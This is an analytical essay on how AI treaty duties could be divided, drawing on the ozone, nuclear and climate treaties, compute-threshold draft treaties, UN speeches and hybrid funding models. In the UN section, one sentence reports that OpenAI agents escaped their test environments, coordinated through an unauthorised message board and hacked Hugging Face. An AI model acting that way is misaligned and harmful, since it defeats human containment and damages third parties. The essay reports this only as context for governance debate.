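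The numerical threshold in Article 5 mostly didn't adjust automatically. The current version counts only the first group of chemicals that the treaty controlled, and a country could qualify only until 1 January 1999. China has kept its developing-country status ever since. When members decided in 2016 to limit another group of chemicals, the hydrofluorocarbons, they kept the old categories and negotiated new dates within them. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while India, Pakistan and several Gulf states have until 2028. This was clumsy, but it let negotiators concentrate on dates and money without having to settle whether China was still a developing country.

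Every UN member has ratified the protocol. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. It is hard to say how much of this success came from the way members divided their duties, because they had other advantages. The main one was that chemical companies could make substitutes at a reasonable price.

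### The nuclear treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had done so: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). These five could join the treaty and keep their weapons. Every other member had to promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections of its nuclear materials.

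The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states had created the danger it was meant to contain. Under the contributor-pays principle, they would have had the heaviest duties. Instead, the treaty gave them a legal status that no other state could gain, however responsibly it behaved.

In return, they accepted Article VI, which requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In practice, this duty falls on the states that have weapons. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states must conclude these negotiations as well as hold them, but the article contains no deadline. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly through American and Russian cuts, yet all five states still have nuclear weapons and China is building more. In 2014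 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, took Britain to the court for failing to negotiate. Two years later, the judges dismissed the case without considering whether Britain had broken the rule, because they found that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

Other members also cannot easily take the privilege away. An amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each can block any change to the date.

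India tested its first nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. It could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has always refused, calling the rule discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel never joined either, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later. The cut-off therefore left the treaty unable to bind several of the states it most needed to restrain. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to allow sales to India for civilian use, which gave it one of the benefits of membership without having to give up its weapons.

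The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did much of what its drafters wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. Many governments seem to have preferred an unequal treaty to nuclear-armed neighbours. The United States and the Soviet Union probably would not have signed a treaty that required them to disarm first.

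The cut-off date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature. This was sensible in one respect, because a future date would have encouraged governments to rush to test a bomb in order to qualify.

### Would any of them work for AI?

A list like the climate convention's would be easy to write for AI, but it could become outdated much faster. Most frontier developers work in the United States and China, just as most emissions in 1990 came from the states in Annex I. Those states' share of emissions took about thirty years to halve. In the counts of notable models given earlier, the American share of the combined American and Chinese total fell from 80% to 63% in two years. The climate convention took 22 months to come into force. At fivefold growth a year, the largest AI training runs would become about twenty times bigger in that time. An AI treaty could still use lists if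 they expired every year or two and no state could veto its own inclusion. Members would have to agree to these rules when they joined, before they knew which states would be affected.

The ozone treaty's more useful feature for AI is a measurable threshold in an industry with few producers. CFCs came from a small number of chemical companies, and frontier models come from a small number of developers, so inspectors would know where to look. But users of CFCs could switch to substitutes, such as another coolant for refrigerators, and the fund covered the extra cost. A government that gives up a frontier AI programme may have nothing equivalent to switch to except another country's models. A fund could pay for access to those, but the government would still depend on a foreign supplier. It would also be unwise to copy the treaty's ten-year delay, since a dangerous model could do its damage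 in a week.

Bargaining over an AI treaty would resemble bargaining over the NPT. The states that are ahead can refuse to join, and a treaty without them would achieve little, so State A could probably insist on keeping some of its lead. The NPT suggests that the other members should get a deadline for whatever A promises in exchange.

A cut-off date would suit AI much less well than it suited nuclear weapons. A bomb from 1967 can still destroy a city, whereas a leading AI model from 2022 is now far behind models that anyone can download. Suppose governments had recognised as "AI powers" only the states that had frontier developers at the end of 2022, meaning the United States and perhaps Britain, through DeepMind. China would have had to give up its frontier programme to join. It would almost certainly have stayed out, as India did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and within three years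 the treaty would have lacked the world's second AI power.

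## Which basis do governments and drafters of AI treaties choose?

Draft treaties on frontier AI mostly base duties on capability. They restrict training runs above a certain size wherever they take place, and they don't add duties for a state that has led in AI for years. Governments have been less clear about which basis they prefer. At the UN in September 2026, many of them asked for access to the technology or a say over its rules, while the United States and China disagreed about whether there should be global rules at all.

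### A limit on every training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of very advanced AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely, which could take decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without approval.

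These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so a new run of that size would be four times over the limit. California's law applies from 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are below California's threshold, but MIRI's rule would probably require the two countries to stop these companies' largest runs.

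The monitoring would apply even more widely, because anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site. Running at half their top speed, 16 of these chips perform 10^22 operations in about 15 days. A university in a country with no AI companies could therefore need the coalition's approval for a three-week project.

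MIRI wants to bind so many states because it expects them to catch up. In 2025 it estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company reached the same level, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before another state did. The duties of states other than the US and China therefore rest on projected capability. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused.

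### What the pioneers would keep

MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its plan, but much of that lead would probably survive, because people could keep using current models. Suppose country A has a model that took 10^26 operations to train and country B has none. Under the plan, B could use at most a hundredth of that computation to train a model. Better methods would normally let B catch up in a little over four years, since the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. But MIRI would also restrict research into such methods, because otherwise the limit on training runs would soon stop working. B could therefore stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

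A's advantage would be less secure if one of its existing models were dangerous just to run. MIRI says governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Both A and B would lose the use of any such model because of what it could do.

A separate text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It uses the same two thresholds, and would count any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as "post-training", with a limit of 10^23 operations per run. A could therefore keep improving its old models in small steps while the treaty's agency watched. The annotations mention a harsher precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships that its members had to scrap. An AI treaty could similarly deal with a head start by naming models that their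 owners must delete.

Both texts also give some states more power than others. MIRI's agreement would start with a council of the United States and China, on the grounds that no agreement can work without them. The council could add members later. *A Tentative Draft* gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats on a 15-seat council. Russia would therefore get a permanent seat and India would not, whatever AI either country could build. The same five are the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But no council member has a veto, and every party has a vote in the conference that adopts the budget.

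The limits could also change much faster than the climate treaties' lists of countries. The head of the agency could change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and no state could opt out of it.

*A Tentative Draft* bases members' contributions to its regular budget on ability to pay, using a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling. At the UN's current percentages, countries that do very little frontier training would contribute more than half the money. The main text of MIRI's agreement has no rule about who pays.

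### Audits instead of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals researchers had made since 2023 and found that most set a threshold in training compute, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A treaty with the lowest threshold would bind many universities, while one with the highest would bind only a few companies.

Some proposals base duties directly on risk. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges, which would set general aims first and add detailed protocols later, like the climate convention. They listed nine possible protocols, on sharing benefits, managing risks and making decisions that the whole world could accept. If a model's risk was more than "tolerable", only a joint international laboratory could develop it. If the risk was "unacceptable", development would stop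 until adequate safeguards existed. A and B would both have to hand over their most advanced work to the laboratory, whichever had started first.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a milder arrangement, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a threshold only if government AI safety institutes were convinced the risk was acceptable. If an institute was not convinced, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and would need the United States and China as members.

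The same institutes would set the threshold, so they would decide which states had special duties. When the review appeared, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes. China had no official one, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. According to the review, an institute may be able to examine a model closely only if the developer is in its own country. State D, which faces the danger but has no developers, would then have to trust A's institute about A's models and B's institute about B's. A regional institute could give D some expertise of its own, but might not give it access to the models.

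A state can also acquire duties by buying AI. The review describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that would certify that states enforce international safety standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. C, which uses a great deal of AI and builds none, would then have to turn away cheaper models from an uncertified state. C would have this duty because it can influence developers through its market, whether or not it had gained from AI in the past.

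### The climate phrase without the history

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) sets out a plan that borrows openly from climate law. The plan comes from the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese research institutes, along with academics from Britain and Germany.

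The plan objects that poorer countries have to follow costly rules they had little part in writing. It notes that seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all seven of the main international initiatives on AI governance in recent years, and 118 took part in none. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each country's development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which seems to mean how well the country can regulate. The leading developers would be responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a right to supervise them.

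An appendix lists two precedents for this rule: the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and the World Trade Organization's "special and differential treatment", which gives developing countries easier trade rules. But all three of the plan's criteria describe a country as it is now. A and B are equally rich and equally capable, so they would owe the same duties unless one was better at regulating.

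If a weak system of regulation lowers a country's duties under that third criterion, A might owe less than B because A went ten years without a law on safety testing. Drafters could avoid this odd result by asking what a country is able to regulate, regardless of the laws it has passed.

The plan does not rank its three criteria, so it would not settle a dispute over how heavy China's duties should be. China would be near the top on technological capacity, but it could ask for lighter duties based on its development level, since it still counts as a developing country under the climate treaties. The United States would presumably object.

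Citing the climate principle may also introduce factors outside the plan's three criteria. The International Court of Justice found in 2025 that the principle takes account of historical emissions. If an AI treaty adopted the principle by name, a government could argue that past AI development must count too, even though the drafters had left that factor out.

| Proposal | What triggers the main duties | Who pays |
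|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Training above 10^22 operations (approval) or 10^24 (ban) | No rule in the main text |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | The same limits, plus 10^23 for further training of older models | Members, on a scale derived from the UN's |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A compute threshold that safety institutes set and revise | No payer named |
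| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Development level, technological capacity and ability to regulate | Development funds, bonds and private investors |

None of these triggers makes a state owe more because it started developing AI early. This is weaker evidence against historical duties than it may seem, because the drafters were mostly writing about restraint, where capability is the obvious basis. They gave little attention to compensation, where the case for historical duties is strongest. The conditional treaty, for example, has provisions on audits, reporting and inspections, but none on who would compensate hospitals if an audited model attacked them.

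### The two AI powers at the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The UN's scientific panel on AI had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. The heads of both companies spoke at the Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September.

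The United States has not chosen a basis for treaty duties, because it rejects the kind of body that would assign them. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He also told the Security Council that the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Every draft in the table except perhaps the Chinese-led one needs American membership to work, and MIRI admits that the political will does not yet exist.

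China wants AI rules to be made mainly at the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, promised in July to work through the UN on the basis of openness, open-source cooperation and shared benefits (China Daily, 2026). Part of China's message to the Security Council was sharper, as the headline of dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026) shows. These remarks are about who should make the rules and who should benefit from the technology. In climate talks, by contrast, China has long argued that the countries that emitted first should do more.

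China may have good reasons not to make the same argument about AI. Its share of frontier development is growing, so a rule that charged for past work would cost it more each year. China also hopes to win over other countries with open-source AI, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A contributor-pays rule would charge it for some of those models, because nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

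The other permanent members of the Security Council were closer to the drafters' position, at least on restraint. France's foreign minister said that developers should not increase AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged governments to write common rules at the UN. Britain wanted transparent companies and better protection against accidents. Russia agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls. As 尚 and 谭 report them, all three positions are about what AI systems can do from now on.

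### Access, a voice and the freedom to build

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven other governments. One way to tell whether a claim depends on history is to imagine that every frontier developer had started last year. If the claim would be just as strong, it does not depend on who developed AI first.

Several governments asked for access to AI. Bangladesh's prime minister wanted technology transfer, training and affordable prices so that the digital divide would not become an AI divide. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo made a similar point and backed the UN's proposed fund. South Korea suggested a global AI hub that would leave no country without the basic benefits. A poor country's need for these things doesn't depend on how long American companies have been in the lead.

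Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have had a chance to shape the rules, since AI will affect every state. Her argument would apply to any technology with worldwide effects, however new. Türkiye's president and Singapore's foreign minister both called for a UN convention on AI in the same month.

Other governments mainly wanted freedom to build. India's foreign minister said each nation had a right to develop its own models. India could still do so under MIRI's limit, but each new training run could be at most a quarter the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina's president promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, which would be hard to reconcile with a treaty that required states to repair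 harm.

Pakistan took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow down frontier AI seriously but told the Security Council that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". MIRI's council of two comes close to what Dar warned about, since the two states furthest ahead would decide when anyone else could go further. The conference in *A Tentative Draft*, where each party has one vote, partly meets his objection. But Pakistan would have only one of perhaps 190 votes at the conference and no guaranteed seat on the draft's council, which would decide whether temporary changes to the thresholds stayed in force.

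No government argues in the eleven quoted statements that the pioneers owe more because of what they did in the past. The quotations are only a sentence or two from much longer speeches, so a government may have made that argument elsewhere. They are better evidence of what governments chose to stress than of what they left out. A country that wants cheap computing power and training soon may see little use in accusing those who could provide them. Few governments could also yet point to serious damage from AI on their own territory.

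Governments come closest to using a historical basis when they make claims about minerals. The Congolese prime minister linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, which the country mines. South Africa's foreign minister linked Africa's minerals to a role in setting the rules and to processing more of those minerals on the continent. Both governments can argue that the AI industry depends partly on materials mined in their countries and that their people should get more in return.

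This resembles Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument that everyone who contributes to a joint effort, including miners, should share in its benefits. Such a claim falls on whoever buys the minerals, so A and B would owe the same if they bought the same amount. It also doesn't show that A created a danger.

Even if supplying cobalt earns a country a share of the benefits, it does not seem to make that country partly to blame for the risks, though a critic might argue that it does. What a supplier provides can justify rewarding it, but a government's responsibility for a risk depends on its control over the work that creates it. The mines' customers decided what to build, and the Congolese government had no power to license or inspect their models. On a more practical level, the mineral states also have bargaining power that Bangladesh lacks, because the companies need their ores.

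### Smaller agreements

A global treaty remains distant, but some governments are seeking a more limited agreement. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for developers to test frontier models before release, and for independent evaluation, common standards and work on a possible international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. The appeal ties these duties to the model, so A and B would each have to test their next system, but neither would be held responsible for systems it had already retired.

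The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, began in September 2025 and brings governments together once a year. Its subjects include safe development, poorer countries' lack of AI capacity and how well national rules fit together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Governments can use the Dialogue to discuss who owes what, but it cannot require anyone to pay. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

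The United States and China also established a China-US AI Dialogue in September 2026, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. A reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether this meant China now preferred the American approach. The spokesperson answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

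The pioneer and the main latecomer are dealing with each other directly because both now have powerful systems. For an arrangement about incidents, it hardly matters which of them built such systems first, since each needs to hear quickly if the other's agents get out of control. But if the two governments record what happened and whose system was involved, negotiators of a later treaty could use those records as evidence when assigning repair duties.

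## Can different duties rest on different bases?

Drafters of a treaty that covered restraint, repair and funding could blend the principles into one score and use it to divide every burden, or they could give each kind of duty its own basis. Mittiga reports that Caney calls accounts that treat all climate burdens together "holist" and accounts that have a separate principle for each burden "atomist".

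### The climate precedent for a single score

The Greenhouse Development Rights index turns the climate convention's "responsibilities and respective capabilities" into one number for each country. Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, calculated it in 2008 as follows:

1. Set a threshold of $7,500 of income per person per year, adjusted for local prices. Income below it creates no duties.
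2. Add up all the income that a country's residents have above the threshold. The country's share of the world total is its capacity.
3. Add up its carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, leaving out those from consumption below the threshold. Its share of the world total is its responsibility.
4. Combine the two shares:

index = a × responsibility + b × capacity

The weights a and b add up to 1, and Baer and colleagues set each at 0.5.

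The threshold applies to each person's income, not to the national average. Baer and colleagues imagine two countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In Fairland everyone earns $5,000, so the country has no capacity. In Unfairland 1% of the people earn $401,000 and the rest earn $1,000, which gives the country a capacity of about $3.9 billion.

For 2010 the United States had 36.4% of the world's responsibility and 29.7% of its capacity, so its index was about 33%. China's was 5.5%. Baer and colleagues projected that by 2030 the American index would fall to 25.5% and China's would rise to 15.2%, without anyone having to move China to a different list of countries. The same index sets each country's share of both mitigation and adaptation costs. If those costs were 1% of world output in 2020, or $944 billion, the United States would have owed $275 billion.

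A year earlier, Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha (2007), in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World*, had calculated the index by multiplying responsibility and capacity instead of adding them, and had given capacity more weight (0.6 against 0.4). They thought it less fair to charge a poor country extra for high emissions than to charge a rich country extra despite low emissions. Both editions accept that other weights are defensible. Multiplying would work badly for AI, because a rich state that had never trained a model would have a historical share of zero and so owe nothing.

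### A score for AI

An AI version could use a weighted sum of four shares. The invented figures below are percentages of world totals for three states. The former pioneer did much of the early research but has little frontier capacity now. The latecomer is close to the frontier. The wealthy state has no frontier developer but is planning large data centres.

| State | Past contribution | Benefit | Wealth | Current capability |
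|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former pioneer | 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Latecomer | 4 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| Wealthy state | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 |

With equal weights, the former pioneer's score is (24 + 6 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4, or 9%. Giving one share a weight of 70% and the others 10% each changes the order:

| State | Equal weights | 70% on past contribution | 70% on wealth | 70% on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former pioneer | 9% | 18% | 6% | 4.8% |
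| Latecomer | 12% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 22.8% |
| Wealthy state | 5% | 2% | 10.4% | 2% |

Any of the three states can rank first. On a $1 billion bill, the former pioneer would owe between $48 million and $180 million. The shares also overlap. Money a country earns from AI raises both its benefit and its income, so the score counts that money twice.

A more serious problem is that a percentage can divide the costs of an AI treaty but not a duty of restraint. In climate policy it can divide both, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Baer and colleagues found that rich countries' duties were generally too large to meet at home, so they would have to pay for cuts abroad as well. With AI, careful supervision in the wealthy state does not make the latecomer's laboratories safer, so it would make no sense to assign the latecomer 12% of the world's restraint.

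The score also works badly for repair. If one of the latecomer's AI agents did $400 million of damage and members divided the cost by equal-weight scores, the latecomer would pay only $48 million, and the former pioneer would pay $36 million even though it played no part in the accident.

### A basis for each duty

The alternative is to base restraint on current capability, repair on causation, and funding on wealth and benefit.

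States with dangerous systems have to restrain them because nobody else can, and equally dangerous systems need equal limits. A latecomer can object that equal limits protect other countries' head start. A treaty with separate duties can answer this objection without loosening the limit, by giving the latecomer cheap access to existing models or a smaller funding bill. The pioneers give something up under such a concession, but nobody becomes less safe.

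Basing restraint on capability avoids arguments about who created the danger, but it still requires some agreement about causes. In *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, Caney (2010) points out that any duty to prevent harm depends on knowing which activities cause it and how much each contributes. A treaty that restricts training runs by size rests on the assumption that larger runs are more dangerous, and members would need evidence for that regardless of their views on historical responsibility.

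Repair should fall on whoever caused the harm, because the victims have a complaint against that party, not rich countries in general. This rule also gives governments a reason to supervise their developers. But proving the cause can take years. Caney cites a projection that the sea around Bangladesh would rise by nearly two metres by 2100, with human-caused climate change accounting for only 70 centimetres. Similarly, a hospital that loses its records to an AI agent may have had such poor security that ordinary criminals would have broken in anyway. Victims shouldn't have to wait while governments argue about percentages, so a common fund could pay them first and then recover the money from the responsible state.

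Funding is the easiest duty to base on wealth, because money from any source buys the same testing or training. But Mintz-Woo describes an objection, which applies well beyond climate policy, that being able to pay for something doesn't by itself create a duty to pay for it. Even if rich countries must use some of their money to remedy the worst problems, those might be poverty or cheaply preventable disease. A finance minister could reasonably ask why $100 million should go to AI incident reporting instead of malaria nets.

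If duties also rest on benefit, a country that earns money from AI has a particular reason to pay for making AI safer, which it doesn't have for fighting malaria. But some benefits should probably be exempt. Mintz-Woo points out that if companies had to give up what they earn from helping people adapt to a warmer climate, they would have no financial reason to do the work. The same is true of a company that protects hospitals from AI-enabled hackers.

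### Filling the gaps

Giving each duty a basis still leaves some costs assigned to no one, such as the cost of harm with no known cause. Philosophers fill such gaps in climate policy by applying a second principle to costs that the first does not cover. Caney, for example, would have the most advantaged pay what polluters cannot fairly be made to pay.

Benefit can also justify a duty when an actor was excusably ignorant. Caney discusses a rule under which such polluters must still pay if they gained from the harmful activity. Under this rule, a university that published an important AI paper in 2012 and earned nothing from it would owe nothing, while a company that built a profitable business on risky systems around that time would owe something, even if it could not have known the danger. Mittiga objects that this abandons the polluter-pays principle for a beneficiary-pays principle. That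 seems too quick, since the rule still applies only to those who helped cause the harm.

The size of the gap depends on how much people knew. Caney thinks those who had reason to suspect harm should pay less than those who knew about it, but sees no obvious answer to how much less. Most early warnings about AI were that it might cause harm. If drafters halved the charge for work done after such a warning, the gap would grow by half the cost of any resulting harm.

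Whether a second principle is a backup or an extra condition affects who pays. Mintz-Woo notes that if states owe something only when they meet several conditions at once, there may be too few of them to cover the costs. If a treaty charged only states with at least 10% of both past contribution and wealth, none of the three states in the example would pay. The former pioneer isn't rich enough, the wealthy state has no past contribution, and the latecomer falls short on both.

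Mittiga's own hybrid changes over time. At first, each state pays according to its current emissions, counted where people consume goods rather than where factories make them. Wealthy states must also ensure that the cost doesn't push any country below a decent standard of living. As emissions fall, the charges raise less money, but the damage from old emissions continues, so wealthy states then cover the shortfall.

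An AI treaty funded by fees on training would face the same difficulty. If members charged $10 million for each large run and developers did 100 runs a year, the treaty would raise $1 billion. If it then reduced the number of runs to ten, it would raise $100 million. Hospitals would still need protection from models already in circulation, so wealthy members would have to cover the other $900 million.

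### When the harm has not happened yet

Most of these hybrids start with a cost and subtract whatever the people who caused it can fairly pay. That doesn't work for a future catastrophe, because there is no cost to subtract from and nobody has caused it yet.

Suppose an AI accident that would cost $20 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, which makes the expected loss $200 million a year. If wealthy states had to cover every cost without a known cause, they would pay that whole amount, and the states whose developers created the danger would pay nothing extra for it. A rule meant to cover leftover costs from bad luck would then subsidize risky development.

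Mittiga's idea of a "risk premium" avoids this. The charge on an activity includes an amount for the harm it may cause, based on how likely and how large that harm is. For AI, states with frontier developers would together pay the $200 million each year. If the accident happened at the end of the fifth year, the fund would hold $1 billion and wealthy states would cover the remaining $19 billion. They would have to promise this in advance, because after the accident each would have a reason to say that someone else should pay.

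The 1% figure is the weak point because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on. If the real chance is 5%, the premium should be $1 billion a year. In practice, members would negotiate the premium, and states with frontier developers would argue for a low one.

Other members also cannot fill a gap in restraint with money. If the latecomer refuses to test its models, they can pay for better defences, but they can't do the testing without its permission. Gap-filling therefore works for funding and for most kinds of repair, but a treaty that depends on restraint needs the states with dangerous systems to accept it.

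### Three states under both designs

Suppose the separate-basis treaty divides a $1 billion fund by the average of each state's shares of wealth and benefit. The three states would then face these duties:

| State | Funding under the equal-weight score | Funding on wealth and benefit | Restraint by capability | Repair by causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former pioneer | $90 million | $50 million | Little or none now | Harm traced to its systems, including old open models |
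| Latecomer | $120 million | $70 million | Full testing and limits | Harm traced to its systems |
| Wealthy state | $50 million | $100 million | Preparation now, inspections once large runs begin | None yet |

Separate bases leave the former pioneer with light duties. It has few systems left to restrain, and it pays nothing for its early research unless someone traces a particular harm to that research. If it published openly and gained little, the main reason to charge it more is that it once led the field, which is a poor reason to take money from a country with 4% of the world's wealth. Some people will still think its duties are too light.

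The latecomer's funding bill falls by $50 million, but its other duties are much heavier. It has to accept the same tests and limits as the leading states, and would owe the full $400 million for the accident described earlier instead of $48 million. These duties are the most likely to make it careful. Under a treaty with a single score, it could pay its bill and say it had done its part.

The equal-weight score barely counts the wealthy state's data centres because they haven't been built yet. Once they gave the state 20% of the world's capability, its score would double from 5% to 10%. Drafters could use projected capability instead, much as Baer and colleagues used projected incomes and emissions, but then the state's entire share of the duties would depend on a forecast. With separate bases, only its duty to prepare would depend on a forecast. It would have to train inspectors during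 construction and use them when a customer planned a large enough run. If the customer were a foreign developer, the developer's government would need duties too, since the wealthy state could inspect the data centre but might have no authority over the developer's engineers.

### Which design could governments accept?

Governments may be more willing to mix principles than their speeches suggest. For *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021) surveyed people involved in the UN climate talks of 2010 and 2011. They asked each person to divide 100 points among several rules for sharing emission cuts. Of the 329 respondents, from 112 countries, fewer than 3% gave all their points to one rule, and more than 80% gave points to at least half of the rules.

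The groups of countries differed most over a rule of equal emissions per person, which received 20.3% of the points from EU respondents but only 5.5% from those in small island states. They differed almost as much over polluter-pays based on emissions since 1990, which received 11.9% from respondents in a group of rich countries outside the EU, including the United States and Japan, and 24.7% from those in most developing countries. Ability-to-pay was less divisive. Every group gave it between 11.7% and 15.5% on average, and rich countries gave it slightly more than poor ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules Among Heterogeneous Parties* (2014), Kesternich and colleagues suggested starting from claims about need instead of blame.

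The survey is a limited guide to an AI treaty. The researchers contacted 5,840 people and analysed answers from about 6% of them, and giving points in a questionnaire doesn't commit a country to anything. The questions also covered only emission cuts, so the results don't show whether delegates would have preferred a different rule for each duty.

Still, it shows one advantage of a score: negotiators can split the difference between two weights. The rich countries outside the EU and most developing countries differ by about 12.8 percentage points on the weight for past emissions. In the AI example, moving that much weight from wealth to past contribution would add $26 million to the former pioneer's bill, which seems a manageable disagreement.

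But governments are likely to bargain over the weights, because there is no fact about which ones are correct. The index's successor, SEI's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*, lets users choose the weights, the start date for past emissions and how steeply duties rise with income. Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) describes a map that campaigners built with the calculator, using equal weights, a start date of 1850 and a "luxury threshold" of $50,000. A rich country's government would presumably choose differently, and Baer and colleagues themselves observe that countries tend to prefer definitions that suit their short-term interests.

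Leading states can also refuse to join. Under a score, every weight affects all of a state's duties, so a dispute between States A and B about the past could hold up the entire treaty. With separate duties, they could accept limits on dangerous systems while the talks about money continued. Both have a selfish reason to accept, because each is safer when the other is restrained. A repair duty that covers only future accidents offers them a similar benefit, since B's systems might harm A, but under one that reaches back ten years, A would mostly be paying.

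If the duties are separate, A and B might agree on restraint and never return to the others. Poorer members could try to prevent this by insisting that the funding rules take effect on the same day as the limits. They have some bargaining power if A and B want them to enforce the limits, for example by keeping uncertified models out of their markets.

### Paying without admitting liability

Rich countries have long refused to pay for past emissions on terms that would imply liability, and A would probably take the same view of its AI record. One solution is to use wealth as a proxy for historical responsibility. McLaughlin defends ability-to-pay in its own right but adds that it can serve as such a proxy in the case of climate change. Mittiga similarly argues that charging for current consumption would make the rich pay most without holding them liable for past emissions.

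For AI, wealth is a much less accurate proxy for history. A and B are equally rich but have different histories. Among the three test cases, the richest state has no history and the poorest has the longest. If members want history to count in an AI fund, they will have to include it explicitly.

Members could do that on a small scale, for example by dividing a tenth of the $1 billion fund by past contribution and the rest by wealth and benefit. The former pioneer would then owe $24 million for its past contribution and $45 million for its wealth and benefit, a total of $69 million instead of $50 million. This is a weighted score again, but it would apply only to funding, where a percentage makes sense. The treaty could state that the extra payment recognises early developers' influence on the technology and is not an admission of legal responsibility.

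States have previously accepted wording that separates payment from legal liability. In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Marshall Islands contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the United States paid Japan $2 million the next year "without reference to the question of legal liability". When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation, but they later created a fund for such damage.

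Some governments would object that this lets A pay to avoid an admission it ought to make. Their objection would be stronger if the clause also cancelled claims about particular accidents. A country whose hospitals lost their records because of one of A's systems should be able to accept money from the fund and still demand that A repair the harm.
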